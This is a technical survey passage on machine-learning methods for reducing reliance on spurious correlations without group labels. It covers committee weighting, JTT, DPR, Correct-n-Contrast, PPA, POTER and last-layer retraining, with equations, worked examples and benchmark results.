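In a committee of five, an example that three members get wrong counts 2.4 times as much as one that all five classify correctly, while an example that all five get wrong counts 51 times as much. A majority vote would treat three errors and five errors alike. Because the formula puts most of its emphasis on unanimous failure, one lucky answer in a committee this small can cut an example's weight from 50 to 4.55, whereas with 40 members it would cut the weight only to 22.

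Kim and colleagues separated the effects of committee size and distillation on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation, for members trained on random subsets:

| Members | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% ± 11.7 | 77.9% ± 3.1 |
| 40 | 81.3% ± 2.3 | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

Adding members raised accuracy by about eight points in both columns. The subsets matter too, since 40 members that all trained on the full dataset reached 78.0%. ERM on the same frozen features reached only 38.5%.

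The final 85.5% compares with 70.6% for LfF and 88.5% for group DRO, which other researchers measured with a larger network. However, the method did use some group labels, because Kim and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point on CelebA by accuracy on minority examples in validation data.

On other datasets, most of the improvement came from the backbone. LWBC's accuracy on the minority images of BAR was 62.03%, above LfF's 48.15%, but ERM on the self-supervised features reached 60.88%. On NICO, a set of animal photographs with varying contexts, LWBC improved on the same baseline by 0.6 points. The backbone also mattered on CelebA. With frozen features from ordinary supervised training on that dataset, LWBC's worst-group accuracy was 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

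### Averaging scores over training

A detector can also combine a model's predictions from different points in training. Without group labels, it is hard to choose the best moment to look for minority examples before the network memorizes them. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the scores from every epoch, a method called epoch-ensemble.

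They also train two biased models together and use each to check the other. This procedure, peer-picking, compares the probability that each model gives to the labelled class with a threshold:

- If both probabilities are above the threshold, both models train on the example as usual.
- If neither is, both models skip it.
- If only one is, the confident model takes a step that raises its loss on the example, in order to undo possible memorization.

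After *K* epochs, the score of example *i* is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{p_{1,k}(x_i)+p_{2,k}(x_i)}{2}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>1,*k*</sub> and *p*<sub>2,*k*</sub> are the two models' probabilities for the labelled class after epoch *k*. Examples with a score of at least 0.8 count as minority examples. Suppose the average of the two probabilities is 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.60 at four checkpoints. The score is 0.81, so the example passes, although the last checkpoint alone would have given it only 0.40.

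A separate debiased model then trains on the two detected sets. The detected minority examples have a weight of one, and all other examples share a weight *r*, which changes with every batch:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{minority}}(1-p_i)}{\gamma\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{majority}}(1-p_j)}$$

Here *p* is the debiased model's probability for the labelled class, and 1 − *p* is proportional to the size of the example's gradient. With *γ* = 1, the two sets therefore contribute equally. In a batch with five minority examples at *p* = 0.4 and 251 majority examples at *p* = 0.95, *r* is 3.0/12.55 = 0.24. If the model then memorizes the five and their *p* rises to 0.98, *r* falls to 0.008. With fixed weights, the majority would then dominate again. The same team had already published this rule, gradient alignment, in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*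 (2021).

To test the detector, Zhao and colleagues added its parts one at a time. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every minority example scores higher than every majority example:

| Scoring method | Colored MNIST, 2% minority | CelebA, 1% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model, scored once | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Scores averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Training only on confident examples added | 95.0% | 61.5% |
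| Second model added | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over time and keeping doubtful examples away from the biased model. The second model adds four to six points, and using four models on Colored MNIST raised the figure only to 99.0%. On CelebA, the second model increased recall from 39.6% to 50.0% at nearly the same precision, but the debiased model's accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 89.1%.

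Detection with very low recall can do more harm than no detection. At the threshold that gave 91% precision on Colored MNIST, the single ordinary model found only 0.8% of the minority images, about ten of 1,200. Gradient alignment then balanced these few images against all the others, including the minority images the detector had missed. Accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 73.6% for ERM.

The main results on photographs come from versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with equally common classes. They are averages of the four group accuracies, at the best epoch on test data and at the last one:

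| Method | Waterbirds, best | Waterbirds, last | CelebA, best | CelebA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.1% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 71.0% |
| LfF | 80.4% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 61.0% |
| Detected sets, fixed weights | 82.7% | 77.2% | 88.3% | 80.5% |
| Detected sets, gradient alignment | 86.1% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| True sets, gradient alignment | 87.9% | 87.7% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

LfF's lead over ERM on CelebA disappears when the right time to stop training is unknown, while gradient alignment loses only about two points. This is a practical advantage for a method meant for data without group labels. However, the detector found only 65% of the minority examples in Waterbirds and half of those in CelebA, and about a fifth of the images it selected on each dataset were majority examples.

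### Product of experts

In language research, debiasing with an ensemble often means training the main model together with a frozen biased model, then using the main model alone. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) applies this method to known biases, for which a developer can design a suitable biased model. According to Zhao and colleagues' overview, later work by Utama and colleagues and by Sanh and colleagues instead uses networks of limited capacity to identify minority examples, so the bias need not be known in advance.

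The usual way to combine the two models is a product of experts. If the biased model gives class *k* the probability *b<sub>k</sub>* and the main model gives it *p<sub>k</sub>*, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

Training minimizes −log *p̂<sub>y</sub>* for the correct class *y*, but updates only the main model. The gradient with respect to the main model's score *z<sub>k</sub>* for class *k* is

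$$\frac{\partial(-\log\hat p_y)}{\partial z_k}=\hat p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

For the correct class, the size of the gradient is 1 − *p̂<sub>y</sub>*. If the biased model is confident and right, *p̂<sub>y</sub>* is close to one unless the main model is confidently wrong. The example then has almost no influence on the main model.

Suppose that a biased model for MultiNLI uses only the presence of a negation word. For pairs with a negation word, it gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.76, the fraction of those pairs that are contradictions, and gives the other two classes 0.12 each. An untrained main model gives each class one third, so the normalized product of the two models' outputs equals the biased model's output. The gradient is then 0.24 for a contradiction with a negation word and 0.88 for an entailment with one. In ordinary training, both would start at 0.67.

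The same calculation explains why the method can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. The combined prediction fits the training data best when the main model supplies only the evidence that the biased model lacks. The main model therefore no longer uses the negation word when it is run alone, although the word is informative wherever the correlation still holds. HANS, a test of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as judging entailment by shared words, cannot measure this loss, so a gain on HANS has to be weighed against any drop in accuracy on the ordinary test set.

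Zhao and colleagues tried the product of experts on images, with biased models from their own detector. These are best-epoch accuracies on test sets without the correlation:

| Dataset | Majority share | ERM | Product of experts | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 85.7% | 80.2% | 92.1% |
| | 99.5% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 79.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44.9% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
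| | 99.5% | 17.9% | 42.7% | 35.0% |

The product of experts did worse than ERM in the first row, even though ignoring colour does not reduce accuracy on that test set. The biased model may have left the main model too little to learn from the majority images, although this problem should be worse at 99.5%, where the method did best of all on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds it nearly matched gradient alignment (85.8% against 86.1%), but on CelebA it was eight points behind.

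### Errors that every member shares

Adding models to an ensemble reduces the random errors of single models, but it adds no information about an example that all of them judge the same way for the same reason. This can happen when the data contain more than one shortcut. In Multi-Color MNIST, a digit's left colour matches its class 99% of the time and its right colour 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' method correctly classified 96.1% of the test images where only the left colour failed to match and 89.7% of those where only the right colour did. When neither matched, its accuracy was 24.3%, compared with 5.1% for LfF, which uses a single biased model. These images are also the rarest in training, so agreement among the biased models may be only part of the explanation for the low accuracy.

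An example can also be difficult for the whole ensemble when no shortcut is involved. On a version of Colored MNIST without any correlation, ERM reached 97.8%, compared with 96.8% for the method of Zhao and colleagues. They explain that their detector tends to select hard examples in that case, which the second stage then emphasizes.

Committee members agree most strongly on examples with wrong labels. If every member relies on the background, a committee of any size gives a landbird on land with the label "waterbird" a weight of 50, the same as a real waterbird in a forest. Distillation lowers this weight only after the main classifier has learned the wrong label. The product of experts has the same problem, because its gradient depends only on the label and the two predictions, regardless of why they disagree.

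Peer-picking borrows from methods for training on noisy labels, including the step that makes a model forget suspicious examples. With noisy labels, the examples that two networks flag as suspicious are probably errors, so these methods try to keep them from influencing the final model. Zhao and colleagues select examples in much the same way but then give them more weight.

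## Training twice and upweighting the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, consists of two rounds of ordinary training. The first round is short and is used only to find the examples the model gets wrong. In the second round, a new model trains on the same data with those examples repeated many times. JTT needs neither a committee nor a biased model that trains alongside the debiased one.

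### The two rounds

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for *T* epochs (passes over the training data).
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new dataset with *λ* copies of each example in *E* and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this dataset with ERM.

The second model therefore minimizes

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)$$

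With *λ* = 1, this is ERM. The error set stays the same throughout the second round, and all mistakes count equally, whether the first model was nearly right or confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues used these values:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs in the first round (*T*) | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies of each mistake (*λ*) | 100 | 50 | 6 | 6 |

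Sixty epochs on Waterbirds is a short run, because the dataset is so small that the model sees fewer images than in two epochs on CelebA. The learning rate was also a hundredth of ERM's, and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty was 1.0 instead of 0.0001. The second round also used the strong penalty, to limit memorization of the repeated images.

Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, so JTT avoids group labels only in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* reports 2025 experiments in which JTT's benefit depended heavily on which groups the validation labels described.

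### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column is calculated from the others:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 81% |
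| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 95% |

On every dataset, JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that train without group labels. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's by a mean of 4.2 points across the datasets, and the largest gap is 7.6 points, on CelebA.

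Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. This is the mean of the four percentages in the last column, so each dataset counts equally however large its gap is. Dividing JTT's total gain by the total gap would give 78%, because CelebA, which has the widest gap, would then count most. The four percentages range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result needs qualifying, since Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO there. Without that dataset, the mean is 68%.

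### The contents of the error set

After the experiments, Liu and colleagues used the training data's group labels to measure the precision and recall of the error sets. They calculated both for the group on which ERM does worst, rather than for all minority examples together. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a recall of 87.5%. Precision was 19.1%, so the whole set had about 49/0.191 ≈ 257 images.

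They also report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data, from which one can estimate the other counts. The last column shows the effect of repeating the set 100 times:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the original data | Share in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
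| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73.0% | 13% |

Waterbirds on land account for 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 of the roughly 30,300 copies in the second round. The error set makes up 85% of that round, although it contains only one in 19 training images.

The first model is a mediocre detector of minority examples. More than half of its mistakes are waterbirds on water, a majority group, and nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water are not among its mistakes. But after upweighting, waterbirds are the more common class on both backgrounds. They go from 85% to about 67% of the images with a water background, and from 2% to about 56% of those with a land background. A model that uses only the background can then do no better than to answer "waterbird" every time, so it has to use the bird to improve on that.

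The same estimates help to explain why JTT's success varies between datasets. In the next table, recall and precision come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them:

| Dataset | Worst group for ERM | Recall | Precision | Error set as a share of the data | Group's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% | 1.2% → 16% |
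| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% | 0.9% → 8% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% | 0.9% → 3.4% |

On MultiNLI, the first model misclassifies almost a third of the training pairs, most of them for reasons unrelated to negation. Repeating such a large set six times hardly changes the group proportions, and JTT closes less of the gap on MultiNLI than on any other dataset. The search covered only 4, 5 and 6 copies for the two text datasets, and 6 worked best on both, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

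The error set for CivilComments is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. It contains about 96% of the toxic comments that mention any of the eight identities and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones, so the first model must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. Including each mistake six times raises the error set's share of the training data from 11% to 43%, so JTT comes close to balancing the classes, as EIIL did on this dataset.

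CelebA is in between. Blond men are ten times as common in the error set as in the training data, but about three quarters of the error set are blond women, who follow the correlation and belong to the rarer class.

### Group proportions and individual examples

An error set with a precision of 19% can evidently be good enough. To test whether the particular images mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, from 86.7% to 86.0%. Removing all the waterbirds on water from the set lowered accuracy by 6 points, to 80.7%. The proportions of the groups therefore seem to matter more than the choice of images within them.

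The swap is a weaker test for waterbirds on land than for the other groups. The error set contains 49 of that group's 56 images, so any replacement set of 49 must include at least 42 of the original ones. For landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, most replacements were new images, so the conclusion is better supported for those groups.

The group proportions may also explain why removing waterbirds on water does harm. With the other mistakes still repeated 100 times, only about 13% of the images with a water background would show waterbirds, compared with 56% of those with a land background. The background would again predict the label, but in the opposite direction. Part of the drop could come from the value of *λ*, which Liu and colleagues had tuned for the full error set. A smaller value might suit the reduced set.

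Another experiment shows that better detection alone would not improve JTT. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that contradict the correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. On CelebA, those examples are mostly non-blond women, and upweighting the whole set does little for the few blond men. A perfect detector would select the same examples and give the same poor result, unless the second round could weight the groups separately.

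*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) offers limited supporting evidence. Its detector flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority examples, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that upweighting a few correctly labelled majority images does little harm, so recall matters more than precision. The experiment covers one dataset and a single run, and the explanation depends on the extra images being correctly labelled.

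### Keeping the error set fixed

JTT and CVaR both give more weight to examples with a high loss, but CVaR selects them anew at every step. To test whether this explains the difference in their results, Liu and colleagues made JTT more like CVaR. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set every *K* epochs with the current mistakes of the second model. They tuned the other settings again for each value of *K*:

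| Epochs between updates (*K*) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates to the set lowered both accuracies, probably because images drop out once the second model has learned them, as they do under CVaR. Liu and colleagues do not establish the cause.

They conclude that keeping the set fixed is critical, but the table shows only that updating it every 10 or 20 epochs hurts accuracy on this dataset. At *K* = 50, the set still changes during training, yet accuracy is slightly higher than standard JTT's 86.7%. Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with *K*, since *K* = 20 does worse than *K* = 10.

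Because the error set is fixed after the first round, it matters when that round ends. When Liu and colleagues varied *T* between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side. A model trained too briefly makes many mistakes unrelated to the background, while one trained too long has memorized some of the minority images and no longer misclassifies them. If it memorized every training image, the error set would be empty and the second round would be plain ERM.

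This choice can require fairly little validation data. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, even a twentieth (993 images) was enough.

### Graded weights from disagreement

An error set can give almost identical examples very different weights. In a task with two classes, an image counts 100 times if the first model gives its correct class a probability of 0.49, but only once if the probability is 0.51. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) varies the weights gradually instead. Its method, disagreement-probability resampling (DPR), also trains a biased model first and fixes the example weights before the second round.

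They start from an objective similar to that of group DRO, but with only two groups: the examples that follow the correlation and the examples that contradict it. The aim is to minimize the larger of the two average losses. If the model always has the higher loss on the contradicting examples, the larger average is simply theirs. One can write it as a weighted sum over the whole dataset:

$$\max_b L_b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\text{contradicts}\mid x_i)}{P(\text{contradicts})}\,\ell_i$$

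Here *b* stands for either of the two groups. The probabilities on the right are unknown without group labels, so DPR estimates them from the biased model. If this model gives the labelled class of example *i* the probability *b<sub>i</sub>*, then 1 − *b<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that its answer disagrees with the label. The chance of drawing example *i* in the second round is

$$r_i=\frac{1-b_i}{\sum_{j}(1-b_j)}$$

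Four invented examples with two classes show the difference from JTT:

| Probability of the labelled class | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training in JTT with *λ* = 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Share of training in DPR | 1% | 16% | 30% | 52% |

DPR has no factor *λ* to tune, but it has a temperature setting that makes the biased model's probabilities more or less extreme. It differs from JTT in three other ways. The biased model trains with generalized cross entropy, as in LfF. The second model starts as a copy of the biased one, because the derivation assumes that the model has a higher loss on contradicting examples, whereas a new or pretrained network has about the same loss on both groups. For most of the image datasets, DPR also applies random crops, rotations and colour changes to make the repeated images less alike.

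The assumption about the losses can fail later in training. Suppose the biased model were perfectly confident, with *b<sub>i</sub>* = 1 on every example that follows the correlation and *b<sub>i</sub>* = 0 on all the others. DPR would then train only on examples that contradict the correlation, and the model could learn the reverse rule, such as "water means landbird". The original objective would prevent this by switching to the other group as soon as that group's loss became larger. DPR's weights are fixed, so in practice the method relies on the biased model being less than certain.

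Han and colleagues compared DPR with results from earlier work, including JTT's. Multi-bias MNIST is a digit dataset with seven spurious attributes, such as a letter and a piece of clothing shown beside the digit:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | JTT | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% minority, accuracy without the correlation | 60.94% | 85.84% | 97.52% |
| Multi-bias MNIST, 10% minority, accuracy without the correlations | 25.23% | 25.34% | 62.21% |
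| BFFHQ, 0.5% minority, accuracy on minority images | 55.93% | 56.13% | 76.80% |
| BAR, accuracy on minority images | 63.15% | 63.62% | 66.11% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 58.6% | 69.3% | 70.9% |

DPR beats JTT in every row, though on BAR and CivilComments the lead is within the variation between runs. DPR's average accuracy on CivilComments is also lower, at 82.9% compared with 91.1% for JTT.

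The gains are hard to attribute to the graded weights themselves. When the second model started from scratch instead of from the biased model, accuracy was 66.47% on Colored MNIST and 55.60% on the minority images of BFFHQ, about the same as ERM. Starting from the biased model but leaving out the image changes gave 63.40% on BFFHQ, so the changes added another 13 points. Han and colleagues did not run the direct comparison, which would use a yes-or-no error set with the same starting point and image changes.

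Their experiments do support two other choices. Drawing examples more often worked better than multiplying their loss, with accuracy of 97.52% against 95.04% on Colored MNIST with a 0.5% minority. JTT also repeats examples by copying them. The final model was generally more accurate when the biased model did worse on data without the correlation. The generalized cross entropy setting that achieved this differed between the two datasets they tried, so it can't be fixed in advance.

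The theory behind DPR is of little use for understanding rare groups. Han and colleagues bound the difference between the two groups' losses by the sum of two terms, one of which shrinks as the square root of the smaller group's size grows. They argue that resampling reduces this term as well, but the term depends on the number of independent examples, which repeating the same images does not increase.

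### Aligning representations

The first model's mistakes can also help choose pairs of examples to compare. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses them to change a network's representations, the lists of numbers its last hidden layer computes from each input. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have nearly the same representation, the final layer must treat them nearly alike.

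Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) begins with a regularized ERM model and treats its prediction for each example as a guess at the spurious attribute. An image that this model calls a waterbird probably has a water background, whatever bird it shows. (Grouping the model's representations into as many clusters as there are classes works somewhat better than using its predictions.) In the second round, each batch starts from one example, the anchor, and adds two kinds of partner:

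- Positives have the same label as the anchor but a different first-round prediction. For a waterbird on water, they are mostly waterbirds on land.
- Negatives have a different label but the same first-round prediction. For the same anchor, they are mostly landbirds on water.

A contrastive loss then moves the anchor's representation *z* towards those of the positives, *z*<sup>+</sup>, and away from those of the negatives, *z*<sup>−</sup>. For one positive, the loss is

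$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z\cdot z_m^{+}/\tau}+\sum_k e^{z\cdot z_k^{-}/\tau}}$$

All representations have length one, so the product *z* · *z*<sup>+</sup> measures similarity and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, with one positive, one negative and *τ* = 0.5, the loss is 1.46 if the waterbird on water has a similarity of 0.8 to the landbird on water and 0.2 to the waterbird on land. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss falls to 0.26. The full objective adds ordinary cross-entropy so that the network also learns to classify.

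Zhang and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. For a class *y*, let *A*(*y*) be the largest average distance between the representations of two of its groups. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$L_{\text{worst}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\le B\,C_1\,A(y)+C_2\max_{g}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(G/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

*B* limits the size of the final layer's weights, *C*<sub>1</sub> limits how quickly the loss can change, *C*<sub>2</sub> is the highest possible loss, and *G* is the number of groups in the class. Reducing the distance *A*(*y*) lowers the limit on how far the worst group can fall behind the class average. The limit is loose for small groups; with the 56 waterbirds on land and *δ* = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.73 times the highest possible loss.

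The results come from three runs per method, except that JTT's CivilComments figures come from the original study. Average accuracy is again in brackets, and this version of Colored MNIST has five classes and a 0.5% minority:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% (20.1%) | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| JTT | 74.5% (90.2%) | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
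| CnC | 77.4% (90.9%) | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 78.5% (90.6%) | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

On the two photograph datasets, CnC improves on JTT by five to seven points and comes within 1.4 points of group DRO. On CivilComments, it does no better than JTT, and its average accuracy is about nine points lower.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on using the first model's predictions to choose positives and negatives. When Zhang and colleagues chose them by class label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, the same as ERM within the margin of error. It was 82.2% with negatives from any other class, 86.1% with negatives that had the same prediction but any class, and 88.5% with the full rule. The distance between groups only partly explains these results, because the variant that reached 86.1% had a larger distance than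 the one that reached 82.2%.

CnC also tolerates first-round errors somewhat better than JTT. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the true colours in place of first-round predictions, then replaced a growing share of the colours at random. With no noise, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% for CnC and 78.4% for JTT. With a quarter of the colours replaced, it fell to 53.2% for CnC and 43.6% for JTT, so both methods still depend heavily on the quality of the first model.

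They report that the first model predicted the background in Waterbirds with 94.7% accuracy. If this refers to the training images, it is less impressive than it sounds, since the correct class label matches the background in 95% of them. A model that recognized the birds perfectly would get almost the same score but provide no pairs.

### Making the first model more biased

Recent work keeps the two rounds but tries to get a cleaner error set from the first. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers. The method, PPA, encodes the class names with CLIP and removes the components in those directions from every image representation. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the remainder. Because much of the information about the bird is gone, the classifier relies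 more on the background.

On Waterbirds, with the smaller of two CLIP models, the effect was mainly on precision:

| First model | Recall of waterbirds on land | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training on the task | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary first round, as in JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| First round without the class directions | 80.4% | 44.3% |

JTT's rule selects about 183 images, including 44 of the 56 minority images, and PPA selects about 102, including 45 of the 56.

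PPA also removes the single factor *λ* from the second round. It divides each class into the examples the first model got right and those it got wrong, then trains a classifier to predict these four groups while correcting for their sizes. To classify a new image, it adds up the weights of the two groups in each class. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, compared with 61.7% and 60.2% for JTT on the same representations.

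The cleaner error set accounts for only part of this. With an ordinary first round, PPA's second round alone reached 81.6% on Waterbirds, so removing the class directions added less than three points on that dataset, compared with 21 points on CelebA. True group labels would have given 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA, so better detection could add little with this model. This agrees with the earlier finding that the proportions between groups matter more than exactly which examples are in the error set.

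However, separate weights do not always help. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* describes a 2024 method that replaces JTT's single upweighting factor with several weights and adjusts them to reduce the worst-group loss. On CelebA, the method did not raise JTT's worst-group accuracy, even on the validation data used to adjust the weights.

### Mistakes caused by wrong labels

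None of these refinements separates rare examples from mislabeled ones. Nearly all of the 70 hypothetical mislabeled landbirds from the first section would end up in JTT's error set. With 100 copies of each image, the second round would contain about 7,000 mislabeled images and 4,900 waterbirds on land. DPR would give the mislabeled images close to the highest weight. CnC would pair them with waterbirds on water as positives, which would train the network to represent landbirds on land and waterbirds similarly. The loss threshold of Ciranni and colleagues would remove borderline mistakes but keep the mislabeled images.

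*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping the first model. Its method, POTER, takes a reference set of minority examples from labelled validation data. Within each class, it gives more weight to training examples whose pretrained representations better fit that set. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so its weight stays low.

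When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds, POTER's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.3%. Group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, although it had the group labels of every training example. Jo and colleagues did not run JTT in this test. A drawback of POTER is that it uses group labels to compute the weights as well as to choose settings, and the labels in the reference set have to represent the minority groups well.

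On the original Waterbirds data, the weights that POTER assigns are similar to those that result from JTT. The table compares the average weight per image, where 1 is the weight under ERM. JTT's values are calculated from the estimated error set:

| Group | JTT | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Landbirds on water | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.2 | 0.3 |

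One method counts the mistakes of a briefly trained network, and the other measures distances to labelled examples. They divide the weight among the four groups in nearly the same way but differ mainly in which images within a group receive it. The swap test suggests that this difference matters little when the labels are clean. If some labels are wrong, however, it determines whether the extra weight goes to real minority examples or to mislabelled ones.

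## Retraining only the last layer with loss-based weights

JTT and its successors train a second network because the first one relies on the wrong feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that the first network has often learned the right feature too, but its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

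The last layer of a network multiplies each feature from earlier layers by a weight and sums the results into a score for each class. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and ERM sets their weights to 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 raises the score to 2, so the network classifies the bird correctly using the same features.

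To see whether real networks are like this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
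| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had never trained on images of waterbirds on land, but it recognized birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the invented example.

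### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), corrects the weights in four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last and compute the features of held-out examples that have group labels.
3. Keep all held-out examples from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression. Repeat with ten random subsets and average the weights.

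The balanced set can be small. The smallest group in the CelebA validation data has 182 images, so each new last layer trains on 728 images. An ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, helps push the weights on irrelevant features toward zero.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for different choices of data in the last steps:

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
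|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM unchanged) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Balanced training data, minority groups left out of the first step | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Validation data that was not used in the first step gave the best result on three of the four datasets. Minority examples that the network has already memorized probably do little to make the new last layer rely on the right feature. The third row supports this explanation, because keeping minority examples out of the first step made them more useful in the last step on every dataset except Waterbirds.

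Refitting more of the network lowered worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all layers from scratch on the balanced validation data, it was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. A few hundred images are enough to correct the weights of existing features but too few to learn good features from.

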